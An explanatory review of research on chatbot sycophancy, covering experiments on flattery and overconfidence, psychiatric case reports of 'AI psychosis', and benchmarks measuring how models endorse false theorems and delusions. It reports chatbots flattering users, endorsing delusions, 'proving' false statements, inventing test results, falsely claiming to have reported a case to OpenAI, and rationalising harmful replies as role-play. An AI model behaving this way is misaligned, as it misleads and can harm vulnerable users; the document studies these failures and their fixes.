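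The direction of cause may also differ between people. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a cycle that often begins with everyday use and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects, but presents it as equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily. Augustin and colleagues separate cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from those in which new beliefs appear in a previously healthy person. For the latter, they think research on conspiracy theories and cults may be a better guide than research on schizophrenia.

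## Does flattery from a chatbot make ordinary people overconfident?

In several experiments, people who talked briefly with a flattering chatbot were more confident afterwards than people who talked with one that challenged them. It is less clear that an ordinary chatbot makes people more confident than using no chatbot. Most of the experiments also dealt with personal quarrels, political opinions or puzzles with known answers, which are very different from a new theory of numbers.

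### Who was in the right

The best-known experiments come from a group at Stanford. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models and report that they endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did.

That figure covers three sets of prompts. The first set contained 3,027 requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The second set contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behavior in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature by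 pasting it onto a document. The models endorsed 47 percent of these acts.

The differences appear to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels them as differences from the human rate. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in the advice set, more than twice the human rate, and "49 percent more often" understates the result. But the rates exclude replies that took no clear side. Only 885 of a typical model's replies to the 3,027 requests were clear enough to count.

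Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or faulted what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to endorse or to fault their actions. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the average difference in ratings between those who were endorsed and those who were criticised.

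| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or from an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live conversation is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Participants rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. People presumably know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so a chatbot's opinion influences them less.

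The two chatbots left people about a point apart, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from praise raising people's confidence and how much from condemnation lowering it, because the critical chatbot was not neutral. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions. One chatbot was to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The researchers considered a neutral condition but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

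Participants also rated replies that told them they were right 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Companies can use such ratings to train chatbots, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. The comparison was again with a chatbot that found fault with participants, and few people would choose such a chatbot.

### Political opinions and self-regard

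Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a better comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked with the model about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their opinion on gun control and how certain they were of it.

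The validating chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one made them less so. The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 on the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare. The validating chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits.

Greater certainty about gun control is not necessarily overconfidence, since a person may have learned a good argument. The self-ratings are better evidence, because a few minutes of conversation about abortion can't make anyone more intelligent. If people think they are more intelligent afterward, the conversation has changed only their opinion of themselves. This is also the closest any of these experiments came to measuring the effect of grandiose framing, though believing that one is above average is much less extreme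 than believing that one has made a scientific breakthrough.

The third experiment separated the effect of validation from the effect of one-sided facts. Some chatbots only validated or disagreed with the participant, while others also supplied facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, and validation accounted for most of the effect on enjoyment. Removing the validation might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making users less certain. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that told only selected truths misled users in much the same way.

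The unmodified models matter most for the question of design because they are the ones companies sell. According to the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Rathje and colleagues found that these models had no effect on people's attitudes. Attitudes changed when researchers told a model to be sycophantic or disagreeable.

### Students with broken code

Both groups measured opinions, which nobody can mark as right or wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates a technical task with known solutions: repairing two machine-learning programs, each containing four errors planted by the researchers. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a flattering chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other.

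Students achieved on average 49 percent of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the flattering one. The 5 percent gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made their programs worse. Students acted on unhelpful advice that confirmed their own mistake in 47.4 percent of exchanges with the flattering chatbot, compared with 3 percent with the corrective one.

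The students also rated twelve statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. The researchers scored each rating by how confident the student was in the correct answer. The flattering chatbot lowered that score by about 22 points in the main regression, though the effect varied with how much a student normally used chatbots. The number of statements that students got right did not differ significantly, so the chatbots mainly affected how confident students were in their beliefs, both right and wrong.

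The corrective chatbot had an unusual advantage. Another model, which had the solutions, identified the misconceptions in each message and passed them to both chatbots. One chatbot had instructions to validate the misconceptions, and the other had no special instructions and corrected them. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have this help, least of all with a theory that its user has just invented, so the difference between the two kinds of chatbot is probably smaller in normal use.

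In pilot studies by Bo and colleagues, the two chatbots behaved much alike when students simply asked what was wrong with the code, because the question contained no belief to agree with. The researchers therefore asked students to write down their own hypotheses first and encouraged them to start from those. Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who thought he had found a way to travel faster than light, seldom asked such neutral questions, and they brought up their theories even when expressing doubts.

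Users may also pick up a chatbot's confidence without being praised. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and prompt feedback on their performance only partly reduced it. The paper argues that AI help raises both people's performance and their opinion of their own competence, but weakens the link between the two, with people of every skill level rating themselves highly.

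### Guessing a rule

The experiment closest to a false discovery claim uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two". The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

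Participants typed their guess at the rule into a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot then showed another sequence that obeyed the rule. After three rounds, a participant had seen 2-4-6 and two more sequences. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose those two.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
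|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as a version instructed to confirm whatever people thought. A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, and 11.8 percent of them found the rule. The difference between that rate and the uninstructed model's lower one could be due to chance, but the result suggests that compliments were not the main problem.

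The main problem was the choice of examples. If the numbers can go up to 100, the narrow rule (even numbers that go up by two) allows 48 sequences, and the broad rule (any three even numbers) allows 125,000. Someone who believes that the chatbot picks at random from the sequences the rule allows will think 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 48) as under the broad one (1 in 125,000). They should therefore become almost certain of the narrow rule after one example. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the person's guess would have shown 8-10-12, or something like it, under either rule, so the example provides no evidence about which rule is true.

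Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about users who reason in this way. Let d₀ be the first clue, d₁ the chatbot's example and h any possible rule. If each user's guess follows his or her current beliefs, and the chatbot picks its example to fit the guess, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

where the average is over many users. The group as a whole gets no nearer to the truth, while each member becomes surer of whichever rule he or she happened to guess. This requires no vanity and no bias in favour of one's own ideas.

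Real participants' confidence changed much less than the theory allows. Those with the uninstructed model gained only 5.4 points. Most of the gap between them and the people who saw random sequences arose because the random-sequence group lost confidence, which was the right reaction, since most of that group had guessed wrong. No group worked without a chatbot. People who saw random sequences were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16.1 percent, against 1.8 percent of those who saw fitting ones), which may have distorted the comparison.

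Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples of it, which is reasonable if the user wants to learn about multiples of two. GPT-5.1 may therefore not have been flattering anyone. Similarly, an amateur who explains his theory and asks what follows from it will get consequences and applications rather than counterexamples. If that is part of the explanation, a company could produce false confidence by making its chatbot follow instructions well.

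### Compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are the strongest evidence against the worry that ordinary chatbots distort decisions. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and where the stock market was heading. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary model, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

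The ordinary model was sycophantic. It offered 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who used it moved away from their initial leanings. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 percent expected the ordinary model to push people apart.

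Confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, but accuracy also rose, by 0.12. The two numbers are on different scales, so we can't tell from them whether confidence rose by the right amount. On matters of preference, confidence rose by 0.12, and there was no way to check whether people had chosen better. Accuracy probably rose because the model's responses included things people had overlooked, and this outweighed the model's bias.

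These results are hard to apply to someone like Brooks. A participant who has been leaning towards an investment for a minute has little attachment to it, and each conversation was about a new task, so effects didn't build up from one to the next. The model's useful information also outweighed its bias in these conversations, whereas ChatGPT gave Brooks invented results.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the Stanford group's finding that people preferred flattery, because the Stanford participants chose between praise and condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann's chose between a typical amount of praise and much more. A dislike of excessive praise would also explain why OpenAI's most flattering update annoyed so many users within days. A company that trains for approval has a reason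 to make its chatbot agreeable, but apparently not to make it as flattering as possible.

### Noticing the flattery

Most people in these experiments didn't notice that a chatbot was flattering them. In Bo and colleagues' study, 71 percent of the students saw no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated them equally helpful and reliable. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. At Stanford, people called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as others said this of the critical one.

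It is harder to say whether noticing the flattery would have protected them. In one of the Stanford experiments, half the participants were told that a reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less and thought less of its advice, but it changed their judgment just as much. However, a person can distrust machines in general without realising that a particular reply is flattery. In the same experiment, people who thought the adviser was more objective were more strongly affected, but they gave that opinion after reading the reply, so it could be a result of agreeing with it.

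Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants about the drawbacks of AI tools, and those who mentioned flattery responded to the chatbots no differently from those who didn't. None of these experiments warned a random half of the participants that the chatbot would flatter them. A warning helped the simulated rational user a good deal, but Brooks kept believing despite suspecting flattery.

### The distance from a false discovery

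No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can convince people that they have made a scientific discovery. Batista and Griffiths came closest, because their participants formed a theory of their own and judged how likely it was to be true. But the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study, was paid $1.10, and had no reason to care about the answer.

The longest conversations in these studies lasted minutes, whereas Brooks spent about 300 hours on his. Nobody knows how the effects change with time. They might grow as one exchange builds on another, or fade as people get used to the praise, so multiplying a one-point shift by the number of conversations would not give a meaningful estimate. The experiments also left out much of what convinced him, including invented test results and a theory that the chatbot had partly written. Because they report averages, a study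 of 800 people would probably miss the effect if flattery strongly affected one person in a thousand and barely affected most others.

### Who is vulnerable?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, because their results held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI. That conclusion is fair for quarrels, but it doesn't follow that almost anyone could come to believe they had broken modern encryption. The traits they list also don't include a history of mental illness.

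Many psychiatrists put more weight on the user's condition. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026), a review of cases and commentaries, includes one commentary that lists socially isolated patients and people already prone to psychosis as especially at risk. Published cases often have another possible cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose manic episode they attribute to drugs. A chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with a slight fever and delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, including chatbot replies suggesting she had supernatural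 powers.

Case reports can show that a chatbot agreed with a sick person, but neither they nor larger sets of medical records can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Olsen, Østergaard and a colleague in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of them. The most common possible harm was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness.

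All 53,974 were already in psychiatric care, so the study could not have found harm to anyone else. Staff also did not routinely ask about chatbots. In *New research*, a statement from Aarhus University, Østergaard says the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", though he also attributes part of the increase over time to greater awareness among staff. The researchers say the study does not establish that chatbots caused the harm.

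Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and identified 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Both sides of the dispute could cite the results. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 24 had previously received outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. A first psychotic episode can follow earlier psychiatric treatment because people with depression or anxiety can later develop psychosis. The researchers judged that chatbots had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

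The high rate of earlier treatment means little, because the search covered only people who had received mental health care. The rate was about as high among patients with psychosis who used chatbots for harmless things such as recipes. The comparison of first episodes is more informative, as they were much rarer in that group, at 18 percent. Bergson and colleagues think that people in the early stages of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life at a first episode, and so may be more likely to learn what a chatbot had been telling the patient.

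The opposing evidence is mostly people like Brooks, who says he had no history of mental illness, and Irwin, who had no earlier diagnosis. If their accounts are accurate, people with no psychiatric history can be affected too. But everyone who has a first episode of mania or psychosis was undiagnosed until then. If 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year, then 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would be having long conversations with ChatGPT at the time.

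Sleep loss is especially hard to classify as either a vulnerability the user already had or an effect of the chatbot. It can bring on mania, and mania also keeps people awake. Irwin was barely sleeping by late May, about two months after he started talking with ChatGPT. If those conversations kept him up, they caused part of his sleep loss. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* proposes that the user's vulnerability and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. That is plausible, but it fits nearly every known case, so those cases can't test it.

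The dispute is also about mental illness, but people can falsely claim a discovery without being ill. The Vanderbilt search included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Researchers have included healthy people in the experiments, but have not yet given them a theory to believe in.

Østergaard has called for verified case reports, interviews with the people affected and closely monitored experiments that vary how a chatbot behaves, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*. An ethics board would probably not let researchers persuade healthy people that they were geniuses, but it might let them recruit people who already discuss their own theories with a chatbot and give a random half of them a less flattering chatbot for a month.

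## How do newer models respond to a false discovery, and what reduces the praise?

OpenAI's 2026 models make far fewer grand claims than GPT-4o, the model Allan Brooks used, and one of them, GPT-5.5, usually declines to prove a false theorem. Models from other companies still do badly on at least one relevant test. No published test appears to cover a false discovery from beginning to end, so the evidence comes from false theorems, excerpts from real delusional conversations, and long chats with a simulated believer.

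### False theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove false statements. They collected problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a language model turn each one into a plausible falsehood. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then improved the wording and removed the obviously false ones, leaving 504. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root (a solution involving the square root of a negative number), and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.

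Another model sorted the answers into four kinds. An "ideal" answer disproves the false statement and recovers the true one. A "detected" answer only identifies the statement as false, while a "corrected" answer recovers the true statement without disproving the false one. A "sycophant" answer offers a proof of the false statement, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that do this. The model's labels matched human labels for 95 percent of 250 answers.

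GPT-5 failed least often in 2025, at 29.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, at 70.2 percent. Some of these failures were probably due to weak math skills rather than deference, because a model that can't solve the original problem may not notice that the altered one is false. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7 percent of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original, but it also "proved" 21.5 percent when it had solved the original and presumably could have seen the error.

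*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by a team in Zurich and Sofia that includes Dekoninck and Vechev, describes a harder successor called BrokenArXiv. The researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of new mathematics papers (February to April 2026) and altered each one so that it must be false if the paper is right. A model passes if it says the statement is false or admits it can't prove it, so higher scores are better. The table compares these scores with the same models' results on research-level questions that have a definite answer.

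| Model | Did not claim to prove the false statement | Answered research questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 56.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

Mathematical ability explains little of the difference in models' pass rates on the false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were about equally good at the research questions, but GPT-5.4 passed more than twice as often on the false statements. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, correct answers rose by 7 points and the pass rate by 34. OpenAI evidently improved something besides mathematical skill, but it isn't clear from the scores what that was. With only 87 statements, chance could move a score of 70 percent by about ten points either way, much less than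 the 34-point rise.

A model could get full marks on BrokenArXiv by refusing to prove anything. GPT-5.5's score doesn't come from refusing everything, since it also got 98.2 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs of true statements.

Both tests consist of a single request about a well-defined statement, and Brooks's theory never contained one. The scores also measure agreement, not praise, because a model can "prove" a false theorem in a sober tone. They are still relevant to amateurs, who usually have no way to check a long, confident proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* singles out non-expert users as the people for whom unsupported claims of proof are dangerous.

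### Newer models in old conversations

Several of the researchers who analysed the logs of 19 harmed users later built *DelusionEval*, which measures grand claims directly. They cut excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' logs. For each user message, they gave a newer model the excerpt up to that point and collected its reply. They did not add the new replies to the conversation, so each prompt contained only the original transcript. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of four behaviours.

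| Model | Claims grand significance | Endorses a delusion | Overstates its own abilities | Affirms the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.6 | 18.5 | 26.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 36.7 | 36.9 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3 | 12.3 | 19.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.9 | 82.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.1 | 62.3 | 66.3 | 76.6 |

GPT-5.4 still affirmed users in about six replies out of ten, but it rarely called them or their ideas historically important. A company can therefore remove most of the grandiose framing without removing the encouragement. GPT-5.4 also seldom claimed abilities it lacked. ChatGPT made such a claim when it told Brooks it had reported his case to OpenAI.

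These percentages don't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. In the transcripts, 81.8 percent of replies claimed grand significance, compared with 45.1 percent when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. Some of that drop was inevitable, because when excerpts are chosen for their extreme replies, new replies will usually be less extreme. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the rerun GPT-4o than with the transcripts.

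All the figures in the grand significance column may also be too high, because when people checked an earlier model's labels for it, they confirmed fewer than a third. The ranking is more trustworthy because GPT-5.1 judged every model by the same definition, though it is an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's products against their rivals, and OpenAI and Google both helped fund the work. Claude, Gemini and Grok were also mostly continuing conversations that GPT-4o had started, and might never have reached that point on their own.

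Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Grand claims nearly doubled from GPT-4 Turbo to the later GPT-4o before falling in GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 made more of them than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, at 2.1 percent. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference to sycophancy overall. In the visible reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the researchers often found the model justifying a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. This could easily happen with an amateur theory, which may resemble science fiction even when its author is serious.

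### A simulated believer

Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, is designed to show how a newer model would steer a conversation of its own, which *DelusionEval* can't do. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which the openly available model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, suggestible "seeker". Some seekers brainstorm wild ideas with the chatbot, while others pursue conspiracies or seem manic. GPT-5 scores every turn, rating the intensity of each behavior it finds from 1 to 3. The chatbot earns credit for contradicting a harmful claim or calming the user, and loses it for flattery, escalation or supporting delusions. A weighted average gives a safety score from 0 to 100.

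In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 on Spiral-Bench and an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, which surprised people because Anthropic markets its models as safe. But when Hua (2025) tested the same Claude model with other simulated characters in *AI Induced Psychosis*, it did quite well. He concluded that Claude was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's type of character but not to his. An amateur therefore can't predict from a single ranking how a model will respond to him.

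GPT-5 also graded itself in the test where it came top. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Paech co-wrote, used human graders as well. A simulated user started from each of 14 opening messages, one of them about developing a theory, and talked for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers ran each conversation twice, once in the public version of ChatGPT and once through the API, the developer interface that nearly all researchers use for testing. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded all 56 conversations.

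In the public version, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and reinforced delusions less. This is the most direct outside confirmation that OpenAI improved the product itself. Kirgis and colleagues also report that the updated model still behaved badly to a substantial degree. Results from the public version and the API were very different, which is a problem for nearly every score in this field, including those from *DelusionEval* and BrokenArXiv. The team also got different results when it tested the same model through the API two months apart, so a published score may not describe the model that users have now.

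Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* (2026) appears to describe Nicholls and colleagues' experiment with the fictional user Lee. Grok and Gemini did worst, and the newest GPT model and Claude did best. *DelusionEval* gives a broadly similar order using real users' messages, so the ranking is less likely to depend on one invented character.

### The same idea from a stranger

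A chatbot might praise a weak theory because it misjudges theories, or because the theory belongs to the person it is talking to. Researchers can tell which by presenting the same idea twice, once as the user's and once as somebody else's. *Syco-bench* does this in its Attribution Bias test, which measures how much more a model favours the idea when the user claims it. If a model rates an idea 8 out of 10 as the user's and 5 as a stranger's, the idea itself can't explain the three-point difference.

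This test probably best fits the complaint about flattery, because it doesn't require knowing what the idea is really worth. But a model that calls everyone's theory revolutionary would show no bias on this test.

*Syco-bench* has three other parts, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's opinions, and plays along with delusional statements. Models' results on the four parts are only weakly related. Companies also compare differently on the mathematical and conversational tests. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on false theorems, but its successor, Opus 4.7, made fewer grand claims than Gemini 3.1 Pro in conversation. A company that reports less sycophancy of one kind may therefore not have reduced the others.

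### What the companies report

OpenAI says that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent with GPT-5, according to *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. These percentages depend on which prompts OpenAI chose and how it defined sycophancy, so they don't measure how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues also found a decrease, but they used different conversations and a different scale, so they did not check OpenAI's figures.

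According to the same article, Google said in April 2026 that Gemini's training now discourages it from confirming users' mistaken ideas. Google wants the model to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact" instead. The article gives no data on how well the training works. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions in about a third of its replies in *DelusionEval*, but the version tested may not have had the new training.

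Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations in March and April 2026 and found sycophancy most often where people wanted relationship advice. Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic used the findings in training and says that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, with a further reduction in Opus 4.8. *DelusionEval* covers Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6 or 4.8, so it can't confirm the halving. Anthropic's claim is also limited to relationship guidance. An amateur physicist gives Claude a one-sided account too, but Claude has read the physics that the account leaves out.

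Even a careful company test may not match what users get. In its safety report on a newer model, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI says it runs its evaluations on the base model, without the safeguards it adds to the finished system, and keeps monitoring after launch. Testing the base model is a sensible way to find out whether it is safe by itself, but it leaves out whatever the product adds, and the product made a large difference in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

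### Changing the training

OpenAI changed how it uses feedback from users after April 2025, and GPT-5's lower rate came after that change. But GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so nobody outside the company can say how much the change contributed. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived would be easier to evaluate, but they haven't tried it.

Petrov and colleagues measured the effect of training on examples of disagreement. They took about 15,000 mathematical problems, made half of them false, and had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, answer them. They kept 13,000 answers that handled a false statement ideally or attempted a true one, then trained the same model on a selection of these. Its rate of false proofs fell from 55.6 to 51.0 percent.

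That is a small improvement for the effort. The model also got better at solving true problems, with its success rate rising from 33.4 to 37.9 percent. A tenth of the training examples were ordinary problems with true statements, included so that the model wouldn't learn to reject everything. Qwen3-4B became better at noticing that something was wrong but still often failed to work out the correct statement. A larger model might gain more from the same examples, because it could more often find the error it is trained to report.

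### Telling the model to check

An instruction can work better than retraining, at least for a single question. Petrov and colleagues told models to check whether a problem was correct before trying to solve it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, with its rate of false proofs falling from 70.2 percent to about 36 percent. It must therefore have been able to avoid many of those false proofs already, but did not check for errors without the instruction. A company could add the same instruction to its system prompt at almost no cost.

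Most of the gain came from "corrected" answers, in which the model proves the true statement without saying that the user's was false. The test counts these answers as successes, but they could easily mislead an amateur. Suppose he asks for a proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, and the chatbot proves it only for n from 0 to 39. He may well skim the algebra, see the word "proved" and conclude that he was right.

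The researchers also had the models repeatedly review and revise their own answers. This cut Qwen3-4B's rate of false proofs by 12.5 points, to 43.1 percent, and the much larger Qwen3-235B's by 7.6 points. Having each model write four answers and pick the one it judged best cut the rate by 5.4 points for the small model and 8.6 for the large one. The reduction could have been larger, but the models often picked a false proof over an honest answer.

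Asking for a confidence rating hardly helped. Petrov and colleagues collected 16 answers to each problem and selected the one with the highest or lowest stated confidence. The largest reduction was 6.4 points, for Qwen3-235B, and came from choosing its *least* confident answer. A user who is reassured when a chatbot gives a high confidence rating is therefore relying on a poor signal.

A less friendly tone is no substitute for changing what the chatbot tells people. Cinoo Lee, one of the Stanford researchers who studied personal disputes, says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that they kept the content of the replies but made the delivery more neutral, and "it made no difference". Telling people that the adviser was an AI hadn't helped either, and in both cases the replies still endorsed the user.

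### Starting a new conversation

In long chats, the model's own earlier words can make it more likely to accept a false claim. Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false one, and then asked it to prove "its" theorem. Rates of false proof were up to 15.6 percentage points higher than in the ordinary test. ChatGPT had named and largely written Brooks's theory, so by the second week he was asking it to judge something that appeared in the conversation as its own work.

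Starting a new chat removes that history if memory is off. How much this helps depends on the model. In the experiment with Lee, GPT-4o's replies were far riskier after 116 turns than with no history. For GPT-5.4, *DelusionEval* estimates that 100 more messages of history raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points, after allowing for what the chatbot had already said, and had no clear effect on sycophancy. The effect of length was more serious in conversations about suicide, where the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent with 350 more messages of history.

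Reminders to take a break reduce the praise less than starting a new chat does, because a user who returns from a break still gets replies based on the same conversation history, although he may be calmer when he reads them.

A fresh chat with the same model is also not an independent second opinion. Qwen3-4B offered false proofs 55.6 percent of the time. If its failures were independent, four attempts would all fail on about 10 percent of the problems (0.556⁴ ≈ 0.096), but all four failed on roughly 40 percent. Because the model tended to repeat its mistake on the same problems, four confirmations from it are much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

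### The costs of disagreement

A chatbot that resists false claims may also resist true ones. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether assistants change their answers under pressure and whether they do so only when the user's correction is right. Models varied widely on both, and a willingness to change did not imply good judgment about when to change. A model that never backs down would do well on a test of false claims, but it would also reject a user's correction when the user had found a real error in its work.

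A low rate of praise can likewise come from a model being less responsive to whatever the user says, rather than from better judgment about delusions. The smallest model in *DelusionEval*, Qwen3.5-9B, claimed grand significance in only 10.5 percent of replies, less than half the rate of Claude Opus 4.7. But it also discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 47.4 percent for Opus.

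Coldness is bad for business, as OpenAI learned when users complained about GPT-5 and the company made the model friendlier. But GPT-5.4's results suggest that OpenAI doesn't have to choose between warmth and accuracy. Users of a warm, accurate model would no longer be told that they are geniuses, and no one has measured how many would leave for that reason.

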